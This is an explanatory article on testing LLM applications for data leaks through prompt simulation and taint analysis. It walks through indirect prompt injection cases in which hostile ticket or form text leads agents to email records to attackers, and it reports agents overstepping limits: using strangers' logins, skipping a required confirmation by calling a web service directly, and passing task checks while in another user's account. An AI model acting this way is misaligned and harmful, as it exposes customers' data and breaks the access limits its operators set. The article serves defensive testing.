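# Prompt simulation and data-flow analysis as tests of whether an LLM application can expose data

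## What it means for an LLM application to expose data

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in response to text. An LLM application is software that sends prompts to an LLM and uses its output, often to call tools. A tool is a function the application can run in response to the model's output, such as reading a file or sending an email. Companies use LLM applications to answer customers, write code and search internal documents, and much of that work requires access to private data. An LLM application exposes private data when the data reaches a person or system that is not entitled to it. Two ways to test for this are prompt simulation, which means running the application on constructed inputs and observing what it does, and data-flow analysis, which means tracing which data can reach which outputs.

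### How the application works

Suppose a company that sells subscriptions has a support assistant with three tools: one fetches a customer's ticket, one queries the customer database, and one sends email. Dana, who works in support, asks the assistant to answer ticket 4127, in which a customer named Maria asks when her last payment went through.

The application starts from a prompt template, a text with placeholders that the program fills at run time. The fixed part of the template describes the assistant's job and its tools, and Dana's request goes into a placeholder. The application sends the finished prompt to the model, which returns a tool call containing the name of the ticket tool and the number 4127. Ordinary program code runs the tool, adds the ticket's text (the tool result) to the prompt and calls the model again. The model's next three outputs are a request for Maria's database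 record, a request to email her the payment date, and a sentence telling Dana that the email has gone out.

*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as a loop of reasoning, action and observation. The support assistant is an agent, meaning an LLM application in which the model chooses which tools to call and in what order.

The model only produces text. The application's code acts on that text, and only the code has access to the database and the mail server. The model's input is also a single stretch of text, which contains the company's instructions, Dana's request, Maria's ticket and her full database record, including fields that nobody asked about. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early study of attacks on such applications, found that models do not cleanly separate instructions from data.

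### Four kinds of exposure

Anyone can file a ticket, including someone who wants other customers' records. If a ticket contains instructions aimed at the assistant, the model may follow them, requesting those records and then requesting that they be emailed to an address the ticket's author controls. The author can then receive the records without ever logging in. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in content the application reads. It is possible here because the assistant can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send data outside the company.

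*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) distinguishes the trusted prompt, written by the system's designer, from untrusted data, which comes from documents, websites or tool results. This distinction alone is too coarse for a support desk, because tickets consist of requests, and some of them should be granted, such as a customer's request for a copy of her own invoice. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as an indirect prompt injection only if the agent follows instructions from a source with no authority to give them and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Mailing the customer her invoice serves the user's task, whereas mailing a stranger the customer list does not.

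Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, ran almost the same test on ServiceNow, a platform that many support desks use. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, his ticket caused one agent to call on others that could read customer records and send email. ServiceNow replied that the system was operating as designed, but it updated its documentation and warned customers. Microsoft and Salesforce did issue patches in the two cases covered in Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). Text in a public web form could make a Salesforce agent return sales records by email, and text in a SharePoint form could make a Microsoft Copilot agent send customer data to an attacker's address.

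Data can also leave an application by routes other than email. Researchers at General Analysis connected a coding agent to a database hosted on the platform Supabase through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to LLM applications. Instructions stored in one text field led the agent to copy private data into a field that the attacker could read. In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase accepts that the risk is real and says it knows of no reported leak of customer data by this route.

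An LLM application can expose data without an attacker through what Lin and colleagues call over-exposure, where an agent sends more than the user asked for or the task needs. For example, if Dana asks the assistant to email Maria's payment date to an outside auditor, the database tool might return Maria's whole record and the model might put all of it into the email. Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in Pokee, an agent app, which sent an auditor a card number and security code along with the payment date and amount the user wanted to share. They attribute over-exposure to tools that return everything they hold and to models that are poor at determining what a given recipient should see. In a test environment they built from 6,675 real tools, 57.07% of the possible chains of tool calls over-exposed something. A panel of language models decided what each task needed, so the figure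 depends on the panel's judgements, and it is not an estimate of how often over-exposure happens in daily use.

An agent can also send the right data to the wrong place. Coding agents often have to show reviewers a screenshot of a change, but GitHub's command-line interface had no way to attach one in a private repository, so some agents put the images in public repositories. The security firm Glow counted more than 13,000 private screenshots from over 300 organisations, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*. The developers had not asked for anything improper, and most probably never noticed.

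In a cross-user exposure, one user's data reaches another user. Suppose the support assistant keeps notes on past tickets. While answering a customer named Ben, it retrieves a note about Maria and includes her home address in its email to him. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this context leakage and attributes it to training: developers train most models on conversations with a single user, so the models have no reliable record of who may see what. It also cites Mireshghallah and colleagues, who measured leakage rates of roughly 40% when agents summarised meetings between several parties, even with explicit privacy instructions in the prompt.

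Ordinary software bugs can also expose data, without any model misbehaving. Asana, a maker of project-management software, introduced an MCP server in May 2025. It took the server offline from 5 to 17 June to fix a flaw that could have let users see other organisations' data, according to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025).

The last kind begins when the model's output enters unsafe code. For example, the support assistant might also be able to attach invoices to its emails. The model supplies a file name, and the application's code opens the file. If the code never checks that the file is an invoice, a ticket that influences the file name can cause the application to open other files on the server, such as one holding the database password. Access rules on the customer database don't prevent this, because the data comes from the server's own disk. *TaintP2X*,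 by He, Wang and colleagues, attributes this class of flaw to developers trusting model output too much. Their search of 4,772 open-source repositories found 15 paths from model output to reading or writing arbitrary files, and 74 to running code or commands.

Real cases can mix these kinds. Check Point Research showed that two ChatGPT accounts could both write to and read from one internal service, even though OpenAI had isolated their working environments from each other. In the demonstration, described in TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the attacker's account sent hostile instructions through that service to the victim's agent, and the victim's Gmail data came back the same way. OpenAI has since closed the path.

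### What a confirmed exposure requires

A source is a point where the data under study enters, and a sink is a point where data leaves the application or triggers a sensitive operation. In the support assistant, the database query is a source of private data and the email tool is a sink. Four conditions have to hold before a tester can call a suspected exposure confirmed:

1. A path exists from the source to the sink.
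2. Protected data travels along it.
3. Someone in the position that the test assumes can cause this.
4. The recipient is not entitled to the data.

A path from the customer database to the email tool is not in itself a fault, because the support assistant uses that path to send Maria her payment date when working correctly.

The assumed position describes what the person behind the exposure can do. He et al. assume two kinds of attacker: remote ones, who reach the application over the network, and local ones, who can place text in files or other resources that the application will read. For the support assistant, the natural assumption is someone who can only file a ticket. A test that succeeds only after the tester has rewritten the prompt template proves little about what such a person could do. In a case of over-exposure, the person in the assumed position is Dana, making an innocent request.

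An attack can expose data even if it usually fails. OpenAI (2026), in the rules of a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting safety problems, accepts reports of hostile text hijacking a user's agent only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. That threshold is sensible for sorting reports, but not for deciding whether an application is safe. Someone who can file one ticket can usually file a hundred, so a 5% success rate would be enough.

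Whether the recipient is entitled to the data depends on facts outside the message itself. Siu and colleagues represent these facts as a graph of permissions, in which user A is linked to A's calendar but not to B's. The application's audience also matters. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), guidance from IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media authority, gives the example of a bank employee who may look up several clients' balances through an internal chatbot, while the same answer from a public chatbot would be a violation. Even people in the same role differ in what they regard as private. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a study of agents that share memory between users, took its privacy labels from individual survey responses, so the same category of fact could be private for one user and open for another.

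### Why a warning is not yet an exposure

A scanner that searches program code for dangerous paths may show that a path exists without showing that the other conditions hold. The tool built by He et al. discards a path if the developers wrote the whole prompt into the code, since no outsider can then influence the output, or if a check along the way makes the data harmless. After this filtering, 101 paths remained in 75 projects. Developers had confirmed 7 of these paths as vulnerabilities when the paper appeared. The other 94 are unconfirmed but not necessarily false alarms, since some developers may not have replied.

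Private data can also appear in a prompt without being used or passed on. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled 763 logins from 99 simulated users in one memory store and let agents retrieve notes from it. Another user's login was among the retrieved notes for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. Even so, one of the models acted in someone else's account in none of 60 runs with one style of note, and in 3 of 60 with another. When the researchers removed the user's own login for an app and presented a stranger's as the user's record, seven models used the stranger's login in 80–94% of runs. A tester who checked only the retrieved notes would have treated these situations as equally bad.

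The opposite error also occurred in the same experiments. In 29 runs, the agent passed the official task-completion check while using another person's account. An exposure can leave no alarming sign, especially if the only check is whether the task was completed.

An alarming reply from a chatbot is often weaker evidence of exposure than a scanner's warning. Suppose a tester asks the support assistant for the database password and gets back a string that looks exactly like one. The model may have invented it, since language models can easily produce a plausible password, and in that case the reply exposes no protected data. OpenAI's security bug bounty rules class a model that pretends to reveal secrets as hallucinating, and put such reports out of scope. IMDA recommends measuring how often the application discloses sensitive data separately from how often it tries to comply with a request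 for it, even if the information it supplies, such as an address, is wrong. A high rate of compliance is a reason to investigate further, but does not confirm that the application exposes data.

The tester can compare the string with the real password or look for it in the material the model received. If the string is absent from that material, this does not prove that the model invented it, because models sometimes reproduce text memorised in training. Real text can also be harmless. Under its criteria for rewarding reports, Google (2023) counts the extraction of an application's initial prompt only when that prompt contains sensitive information.

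### The two methods

Data-flow analysis starts from sources and sinks. In taint analysis, the form that He and colleagues use, the analyst attaches a label, the taint, to data at a source, and a program follows the label through the application's code and checks whether it reaches a sink. To look for leaks from the support assistant, the analyst labels the result of the database query and checks whether the label reaches the email tool. To look for injection, the analyst labels the ticket's text, or the model's output, and checks whether the label reaches the function that opens files. The analyst can often do this without running the application, so the analysis can cover branches of the code that tests miss. The model call is harder to trace because no line of the application's code connects particular words in the prompt to particular words in the answer, so the analyst has to assume which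 parts of the prompt influence which parts of the answer.

Prompt simulation tests how an application behaves when it runs on simulated prompts, which are written or generated inputs that stand in for a user or for hostile content. For the support assistant, these could be a few hundred tickets, some innocent and some hostile, together with a database of made-up customers. For each run, the tester records a trace, the sequence of prompts, model outputs, tool calls and tool results. The tester then applies an oracle, a rule that decides from the trace whether the run counts as an exposure. A simple oracle for this assistant would flag any email that contains one customer's data and goes to another customer's address. If the email to Ben contains Maria's address, and the trace shows that it came from the database, the tester has observed an exposure. A run without a leak is much weaker evidence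 that the application can't expose data, since the model may respond differently to the same ticket the next time.

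## How simulated prompts are built and run

A test case includes a simulated prompt, but the tester also has to decide who wrote the ticket, what data the application holds and what would count as a failure.

### The parts of a test case

The tester first chooses whom to simulate, because that person's access limits what the test can change. If the person can only file tickets, the tester can't change the prompt template or the customer database. IMDA separates direct tests, in which the attacker types into the application's own interface, from indirect tests, which cover indirect prompt injection. The tester would use an indirect test to simulate a stranger who files tickets, and a direct test to simulate Dana asking for records she has no right to see.

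The starting state is the data the application holds when the run begins. For the support assistant, this is a database of made-up customers. Some of their records should contain planted markers, which are unique fake secrets, such as a street name that occurs nowhere else. If a marker turns up in an email to the wrong person, the model can't have invented it. IMDA recommends such markers but warns that they can change how an application behaves, so a tester should use few.

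Gaps in the test data also matter. In the *GapLeak* (2026) experiments, agents that lacked information they needed turned to sources they were not authorised to use. Telling the agents to use the least access necessary only partly reduced the resulting disclosures, and the agents then completed fewer tasks. A test database in which every record is complete would not reveal this behaviour. For the support assistant, the tester could delete the payment date from Maria's record and see where the assistant looks for it.

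The text under test can enter at four places:

- a user message, such as the request Dana types
- a retrieved document, such as a help article that the application looks up
- a tool result, such as the text of a ticket
- a tool description, which tells the model what a tool does and how to call it

The hostile text has to go somewhere the assumed attacker can write. Any customer can write a ticket, but perhaps only staff can edit help articles. The company writes the descriptions of its own tools, but an MCP server run by another firm supplies the descriptions of that server's tools. A test that puts hostile text in the server's descriptions assumes that the other firm is hostile or that someone has broken into its server.

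For indirect tests, IMDA advises listing the outside sources that the application reads, planting hostile text in a few of them, and then sending innocent requests that lead the application to read it. Where this is hard to arrange, the tester can insert the text directly into the model's input, where content from the outside source, such as a ticket, would normally appear. This is quicker, but it skips part of the path that outside text would take, such as a ticket form that might cut off long messages. A leak found this way shows how the model handles the text, but the tester still has to show that an outsider could get the text there.

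The tester must be able to check the forbidden outcome in the trace. A short program can check "No email contains Ben's marker unless it goes to Ben", but "The assistant protects customer data" is too vague. Writing down a required outcome also helps, because an assistant that refuses every request would pass every leak test. IMDA therefore recommends including legitimate requests and measuring how often the application wrongly refuses them.

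The table below sets out one complete case for the support assistant. Carl is a made-up customer whose part the tester plays.

| Part of the case | Choice for this test |
|---|---|
| Assumed person | Carl, a customer who can file tickets and read the replies |
| Starting state | 50 made-up customers; Ben's record contains a planted marker as its street name |
| Placement | The body of Carl's ticket, which reaches the model as a tool result |
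| Test text | A genuine question about Carl's last payment, plus text aimed at getting Ben's record sent to Carl |
| Request that starts the run | Dana asks the assistant to answer Carl's ticket |
| Forbidden outcome | The assistant calls the email tool with Ben's marker in the message and an address other than Ben's |
| Required outcome | Carl receives the date of his last payment |
| Reset | Restore the database, delete the assistant's notes and sent mail, and start a new conversation |

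To run the case, the tester files the ticket, sends Dana's request and lets the assistant work until it finishes or reaches a step or time limit. The email tool in the test copy should record messages without delivering them.

The reset matters most when the assistant keeps notes. If it writes Ben's address into a note during one run, a later run may leak the address from the note, and the tester would blame the wrong ticket. In the University of Washington master's thesis *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Jannawar (2026) recommends a test environment that mirrors the real configuration but shares no data stores or logs with it. The tester has to remove any markers from a database before it goes back into use, or real users may see them. The test logs need protection too, because they record which attacks worked.

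A failed request is easy to mistake for a safe response. Jannawar notes that a target may drop requests when a test program sends too many at once, and that his own scoring program can't distinguish such an error from a weak reply. Runs that end in an error should therefore count as missing results.

Building a test copy takes work, so researchers have made shared ones. The best known is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent simulated tools for jobs such as email and banking, sets it ordinary tasks, and plants hostile instructions in the data that the tools return. Researchers still use it widely to compare defences. However, few tasks in AgentDojo and similar test sets require the agent to act on what it reads. A defence that makes an agent disregard all requests in its data can therefore score well on AgentDojo and still be useless on a support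 desk, where the tickets consist of requests. A company also can't infer from an AgentDojo score how its own application will behave with its own tools and records.

### Simulating ordinary users

In ordinary-user simulation, the tester writes requests that Dana might make on a normal day and checks where the data goes, to find leaks that happen without anyone trying to cause them. Most of this work concerns contextual privacy, the idea that whether it is appropriate to share a fact depends on who receives it and for what purpose.

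*PrivacyLens* (Shao et al., 2024), an early test of this kind, gave a model the written record of an agent's work up to the last step and examined the action the model then chose. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) tested complete runs instead. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama-3 and Claude carried out tasks on simulated websites with access to personal information, and the test measured whether they used sensitive information only where the task needed it. The agents were prone to using it unnecessarily, and extra instructions in the prompt reduced the leakage.

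Zharmagambetov also compared the full runs with questioning a model about privacy, and found the full runs more realistic. A reason is probably that a model can state a privacy rule correctly and still fail to apply it. For example, it may answer that an auditor shouldn't see a card number, but still paste a whole customer record into an email because the record was the last thing it read.

To test the support assistant for over-exposure, the tester could plant a different marker in each field of Maria's record that an auditor doesn't need, then have Dana ask the assistant to email the auditor Maria's payment date. Any marker in the email is an over-exposure and identifies the exposed field. Before the run, someone has to decide which fields the auditor needs, and this is the hard part. If the request is "send the auditor whatever is relevant", reasonable people may disagree, so the result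 will depend on who wrote the test case.

In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) avoided that decision by testing against rules developers had already written. They studied agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Many skills contain safety rules in plain language, such as requiring the user to confirm before the agent publishes a document. The researchers' system turns each rule into a forbidden pattern in the trace. For the publishing rule, the pattern is a user's request that leads to a publishing action with no confirmation step in between. The system then generates innocent requests, runs each one several times in an isolated environment, and checks the traces for the pattern. The final check is a graph search, so no language model has to judge whether a violation occurred.

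Of 402 skills from a public marketplace, 120 (29.9%) broke at least one of their own rules. In one case, a user asked an agent to publish a document in Coda, a document-management service. The skill's instructions specified a command with a confirmation setting. The command didn't exist, so the agent contacted Coda's web service directly and published the document without confirmation.

The 29.9% includes broken rules other than leaks, such as deleting a document without asking, so it is not a leak rate. Even the Coda case is a doubtful exposure, because the user had asked for the document to be published. Li and colleagues also define an innocent request broadly, allowing claims that the agent can't verify, such as that a matter is urgent or that a manager has approved it. Real users make such claims, but so do people trying to get around a rule. The result is best read as evidence that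 written safety rules often fail even without hidden instructions.

*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025) also blurs the line between ordinary and hostile users. In its simulation, one agent represents the person the data is about, a second holds the data, and a third, the recipient, tries to get it. A privacy norm defines what the holder may not share with the recipient. In the basic version, the recipient has straightforward instructions. A program then rewrites those instructions to find more effective ways to obtain the data, which makes the recipient an attacker. In both versions, a breach counts only if an agent calls an application with the sensitive content, not if it merely says it would share the data.

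### Simulating hostile users and hostile content

The simplest adversarial test is a fixed list of prompts. IMDA describes each hostile prompt as a combination of a technique (the manner of asking) and a goal (the harmful result), so 10 goals and 20 techniques give 200 prompts. Because the list is fixed, the tester can rerun it after changing the model or the prompt template and compare the results directly.

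Public lists of test prompts exist, but IMDA recommends none for data leakage, because the sensitive data differs from one application to the next. In one of its case studies, the testing firm Advai tested CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspected scams sent to it on WhatsApp. Advai started with public collections, including 300 prompts from one and 100 from another, and then added 386 prompts written by people for CheckMate. According to IMDA, the public prompts gave a quick first view, and the tailored ones were essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service.

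Writing hundreds of prompts by hand is slow, so testers often have a language model produce variants. In another of IMDA's cases, the software company Fourtitude wrote 68 questions on subjects such as race and religion for its customer-service chatbots. The testing firm AIDX used language models to turn them into 680 prompts and combined these with ten attack techniques. The same method would work for testing whether an application leaks data. But the variants cover the same topics as the original questions, so if none of those was about refunds, the variants are unlikely to be either.

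A list of test prompts can also miss failures that occur only in some languages. According to IMDA, the safeguards on a manufacturer's internal chatbot could pass tests in English but failed in Chinese. A tester should therefore run each case in every language the application supports. Some cases also need several messages, since an application may refuse a request at the start of a conversation and grant it later.

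How much a test finds also depends on which prompts are in the list. In *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the application's job, the attacker's task, and the wording meant to make the model switch from one to the other. They tried every combination of 37 jobs, 185 attacker tasks and 21 wordings, for a total of 143,745 queries.

Thirty of the jobs came from real applications. The researchers sampled them from over 200 system prompts (the developer's fixed instructions to the model) behind OpenAI's GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT. The other seven were standard research tasks, such as deciding whether a message is spam. Of the planted tasks, 86 were harmless in themselves and 99 broke the rules that model makers set for their models. Five of the wordings were simple, and 16 were complex, such as elaborate role-play scenarios.

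The researchers ran the main experiments on three models and later repeated them on a newer one, GPT-5-mini. The table gives trigger rates, the share of test runs in which the targeted behaviour occurred, for one of the original models and for GPT-5-mini.

| Condition | Llama3-8B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs from real applications | 32.04% | 28.3% |
| Research jobs | 11.86% | 6.62% |
| Harmless planted tasks | 48.44% | 43.14% |
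| Rule-breaking planted tasks | 13.29% | 10.26% |
| Simple wordings | 39.71% | 32.05% |
| Complex wordings | 24.63% | 21.74% |

Real applications were more vulnerable than research ones on every model, which Cui and colleagues attribute to how open-ended the jobs are. A virtual companion that will talk about anything followed the planted task in 63.24% of runs with Llama3, whereas a spam detector that may answer only "spam" or "not spam" did so in 5.95%. The difference may therefore depend more on how narrowly the developer defined the job than on whether the application is real. A support assistant probably falls in between, since it has a definite purpose but must handle whatever customers write.

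Simple wordings work better than complex ones. Cui and colleagues suggest that safety training has already covered many of the elaborate attacks, and that a plain instruction looks like an ordinary user request. A test list made up mostly of elaborate published attacks can therefore make an application look safer than it is. The gap between harmless and rule-breaking tasks suggests a similar problem with a list whose goals are all obviously criminal, which could miss harmful requests that look routine. Emailing a customer record, for example, is normal office work, and whether it does harm depends on who receives it, which the wording of a ticket may not reveal.

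These figures give the share of runs in which the reply was relevant to the planted task and was not a refusal. They do not measure how often an application would expose data. The researchers ran system prompts from real applications on models in the laboratory, without giving the models tools or attacking any live application. GPT-4o-mini classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 92 of 100 held-out examples. To expose data after following a planted instruction, the support assistant would still have to fetch Ben's record and send it to Carl.

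### Searching with feedback

Unlike a fixed list, a search uses the application's responses to choose the next prompts. The program runs a batch of prompts, scores each run by how close it came to the forbidden outcome, keeps the highest-scoring prompts, has a language model rewrite them, and runs the new batch. With the support assistant, a ticket that leads it to open Ben's record would score higher than one it only answers, even if no email follows. The program would then try variants of that ticket.

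Li and colleagues used a search of this kind for their innocent requests. Their system scores how far each trace progresses towards the forbidden pattern and learns which ways of rewriting are most productive. It took 11 minutes per skill on average. The system found about 29% fewer violations without the progress score, about 35% fewer without the part that favours productive rewriting methods, and about 53% fewer without rewriting by a language model. Feedback helped, but the language model's ability to produce sensible new requests mattered more.

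*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* uses search to improve the attacker's instructions, then the defender's in response, and repeats the cycle. This suits a company that wants to fix problems as well as find them, because each improved defence is immediately tested against an attacker that can adapt.

In his thesis, Jannawar tried to measure how much a search adds to a fixed list of prompts. He collected 279 prompts from hacking competitions, an industry contest and published research, and ran them against three chatbots he built: a basic one, one with stricter instructions, and one that also retrieved documents. He used GPT-4o to judge the replies. The list produced 111 full or possible successes against the basic chatbot and 38 against the stricter one. He then ran an evolutionary search, which keeps the highest-scoring prompts in each generation and rewrites them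 to make the next. The search reached what he calls a breakthrough on all three chatbots within three to five generations.

Jannawar's results don't establish his conclusion that the search succeeds where the list fails. He writes that the targets the search broke had resisted the whole list, but 38 of the listed prompts had already worked on the stricter chatbot. That is 19% of the 197 that applied to it, since the other 82 were about document retrieval. He ran the search only once per chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the outcome was luck. He also labels the rates in his summary of the list's results "expected", so it is unclear whether all of them were measured.

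The biggest problem is the definition of a breakthrough, which is a score of at least 0.85 out of 1. The score is the sum of six quantities, including the absence of refusal phrases, matches with patterns typical of passwords and system prompts, and the length of the reply. An invented password can match such a pattern as well as a real one. A convincing comparison would give the list and the search the same number of attempts, repeat both several times, and count only the runs in which a planted marker leaked.

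Jannawar did use planted markers in a separate test of the chatbot that retrieved documents. He put ten of them into restricted files, and four appeared in the chatbot's replies. This is much better evidence than the breakthrough scores, because the markers existed nowhere else. He also adapted prompts by hand against the same chatbot. He wrote ten prompts aimed at particular documents, looked at the results, and wrote ten more. Four of the first set succeeded, and seven of the second. With so few prompts the difference could easily be chance, though one would expect an improvement.

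Fixed test sets underestimate how well attackers do when they adapt to a defence. A reasonable plan is to keep a fixed list of test prompts for comparing versions of the application, use a search to find new ones, and add those to the list. The choice of starting prompts matters because a search that rewrites them tends to produce similar ones. Starting prompts can come from past incidents, staff who know the application, or a map of its data flows.

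### What a leak or its absence shows

Suppose Carl's ticket works, and the recorded mail contains a message to Carl with Ben's marker in it. This shows that the application, with this model, prompt template, set of tools and data, sent one customer's data to another at least once. One such run refutes the claim that this can't happen. Estimating how often it happens takes repeated runs of the same case, and it might not happen at all if the company switched to another model.

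If the tester runs 200 hostile tickets and none leaks anything, this shows little, because the model may respond differently next time and the 200 tickets are a tiny sample of what people could write. The tickets may also resemble one another more than the tester realises. If they all rely on elaborate role-play, Cui and colleagues' findings suggest that a plainer ticket might have caused a leak.

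The tickets may also have failed for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a broken email tool in the test copy or the assistant never opening the tickets. The tester can rule out much of this by reading a few traces to check that the hostile text reached the model. The tester can also run a case in which the marker should arrive, such as Ben asking which address the company has on file for him. If the recorded mail to Ben doesn't contain the marker, something is wrong with the test, and the 200 clean runs are weak evidence that the assistant is safe.

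Even a well-built test covers only the parts of the application that its prompts reach. For example, the support assistant might have a rarely used function that forwards unanswered tickets to an outside contractor after three days. If every test run ends within a few minutes, the function will never run, however many tickets are submitted, but anyone who read the code would see it.

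## Tracing data through the application's code

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. Most static tools for LLM applications use taint analysis, which follows a label from a source to a sink.

### Following a label through ten lines

The Python program below is a simplified support assistant. It answers a ticket by email and attaches a file, which should be an invoice. The program fixes the order of the steps, and the model supplies only the text of the email and the name of the file.

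```python
 1  def load(name):
 2      return open(name, "rb").read()
 3  def answer(ticket_id):
 4      ticket = fetch_ticket(ticket_id)
 5      prompt = TEMPLATE.format(text=ticket.text)
 6      reply = model.chat(prompt)
 7      filename = reply.attachment
 8      invoice = load(filename)
 9      send_email(ticket.sender, reply.body, invoice)
10      mark_answered(ticket_id)
```

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a stranger who files a ticket can influence which file the program opens. The source is the ticket's text in line 5, and the sink is the `open` function in line 2. The analyst enters both in the analyser's configuration, and the analyser applies four rules:

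1. **Assignments.** If a value carries the label, so does any variable that the program builds from it. In line 5, `prompt` gets the label because it contains the ticket's text.
2. **Calls.** The label passes from a function's argument to the matching parameter inside the function, and from the function's return value to the variable that receives it. If `filename` carries the label in line 8, so does `name` in line 1.
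3. **Sanitisers.** Code that makes the data harmless removes the label. A check between lines 7 and 8 that the file is one of the sender's own invoices would do this.
4. **Sinks.** If a value with the label reaches a sink, the analyser reports the path, line by line.

The program has no such check, but an ordinary analyser would still report nothing, because the label stops at line 6. To follow data through a call, an analyser needs either the called function's code or a data-flow summary, which states which inputs influence the output. Analysers come with summaries for many common libraries. A model call has no code to follow, and no fixed summary fits it, because the influence of each input depends on the rest of the prompt. According to *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), existing analysers either treat the call as opaque, which cuts every path through it, or label the whole output.

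The analyst can restore the path by marking the model's output, `reply`, as a new source. The label then passes to `filename` in line 7, into `load` as `name`, and to `open` in line 2. The analyst still has to show that a stranger can influence the reply. It is reasonable to assume this here because the prompt contains the stranger's ticket. Newer methods, such as the one in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), are meant to predict which prompt inputs reach the output.

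A new label on the model's output is enough to look for injection, but not for leaks. Suppose line 5 also put Maria's database record into the prompt, and the analyst wanted to know whether the record could reach `send_email`. The model writes every email, so a label meaning "this came from the model" would flag them all without showing which could contain private data. The analyser has to carry the record's own label from the prompt to the output. The simplest way is to give the output every label in the prompt, but then even a reply containing only "Thank you for your message" gets the label of Maria's record.

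### TaintP2X and its predecessors

LLMSmith, an early tool of this kind, was published by Tong Liu and colleagues in 2024. It combines lightweight static analysis with tests to look for ways to make an LLM application run an attacker's code. They tried it on 11 frameworks and 50 applications. TaintP2X, by He and colleagues, was built to cover more kinds of sink and to search thousands of applications without running them.

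TaintP2X starts with 97 known sources. Of these, 49 are interfaces of model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and 48 belong to gateways, which are libraries such as LangChain that connect applications to the providers. Developers often wrap these interfaces in their own functions. In the example, `model.chat` might be such a wrapper. TaintP2X therefore extracts the code around each known call and uses a language model to check whether the surrounding function also returns model output. If it does, TaintP2X treats that function as a source too.

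The tool then follows labels forwards from the sources and traces backwards from 236 sink functions, which open files, run commands, query databases or send data over a network. It keeps the paths where the two searches meet. A language model then reviews whether each path can be influenced from outside and whether it has working checks, and discards the harmless ones.

Judging whether a check works is difficult. The developers of gpt-engineer, a program that lets a model edit a folder of code, wrote a check to keep edits inside that folder, but He and colleagues showed that model output could still make the program write a file elsewhere on the computer. An analyser that treated the check as a sanitiser would have dismissed a real flaw.

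He and colleagues measured what each part of the tool contributes by adding the parts one at a time.

| Parts in use | Flagged | Real | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following labels from the known sources | 218 | 79 | 139 |
| Also finding developers' own wrappers | 263 | 95 | 168 |
| Also reviewing each path for working checks | 132 | 85 | 47 |
| Also reviewing whether outsiders can influence the prompt | 114 | 78 | 36 |

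The two reviews raise the share of real flaws among the flagged items from 36% to 68%, but they also reduce the number of real flaws from 95 to 78. That is a loss of 17, although the paper counts only 4 as missed. These totals also don't match the 101 paths that the paper reports for the same repositories, so the table is best read as showing the direction of each effect. A separate check provides better evidence for the reviews. Three security experts examined 100 randomly chosen paths, and their agreement with the language model was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

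He and colleagues also tested TaintP2X on 35 known vulnerabilities. It found 27, while LLMSmith found 17 and AgentFuzz, a tool that tests running agents, found 7. Much of the difference comes from cases that the older tools couldn't analyse because they didn't support the framework or the type of flaw. LLMSmith was built to find flaws in which model output leads to running code or commands, and it could handle only the 22 cases of that kind. It found 17 of them and TaintP2X found 18. AgentFuzz could handle 12 cases and found 7, while TaintP2X found 10 of the same 12. TaintP2X missed two flaws that LLMSmith found and two others that AgentFuzz found, so a company with enough time would have reason to run more than one tool.

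### What an unconfirmed path means

For the large scan, He and colleagues collected 41,266 repositories that called a model and contained a sensitive function, and kept the 4,772 with at least 50 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Most of the 101 paths TaintP2X reported led to running code or opening files. Nine led to network requests, two to email attachments and one to a database query, so few ended where data directly leaves the application. But someone who can run code on a server can usually read the data the server can.

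Developers had confirmed only seven of the paths, partly because He and colleagues had sent only 40 reports. The researchers held back the others mainly because an advisory already covered the flaw, the impact was low, or the code was a test or demonstration.

Even a correctly traced path may expose less data than it seems to. If TaintP2X reported the path in the ten-line program, the report would be correct, because nothing checks the file name between the model's reply and `open`. But the company might run the program under an account that can read only the invoice folder. A ticket could then cause the program to send the wrong invoice, but not the file with the database password. Such protections, which act only while the program runs, were one of the three causes of false alarms that He and colleagues found. The others were functions that merely resembled model calls and sinks that the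 developers had called safely.

### Leaks between users

Ordinary taint analysis cannot express which customer is allowed to see which data. The same code emails each customer their own payment date, so the path from the database to the email tool looks the same whether the data goes to the right customer or the wrong one.

*Detecting Data Leaks in Multi-User LLM Apps via Automated User-Scoped Taint Analysis* (Sen and Liu, 2026) addresses this by adding the user's identity to the label. Its example is a calendar assistant designed for one person on one computer. To save time, the assistant stores each answer in a temporary cache under the text of the question. If two people use it on a shared server and both ask what today's first event is, the second person gets the first person's appointment, even though nobody attacked the assistant and the model made no mistake.

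The analyser Access Flow Guard labels each input with the user it came from. It then works out which labelled data each variable *p* could refer to when the program runs. *T<sub>A</sub>(p)* is the set of data from user A that *p* could refer to, and *T<sub>B</sub>(p)* is the set from user B. The analyser reports *p* as a possible leak if neither set is empty, because data from both users can then reach *p*. In the calendar assistant, this happens in the cache. When data passes through a model call, the analyser gives the output the labels of all the inputs.

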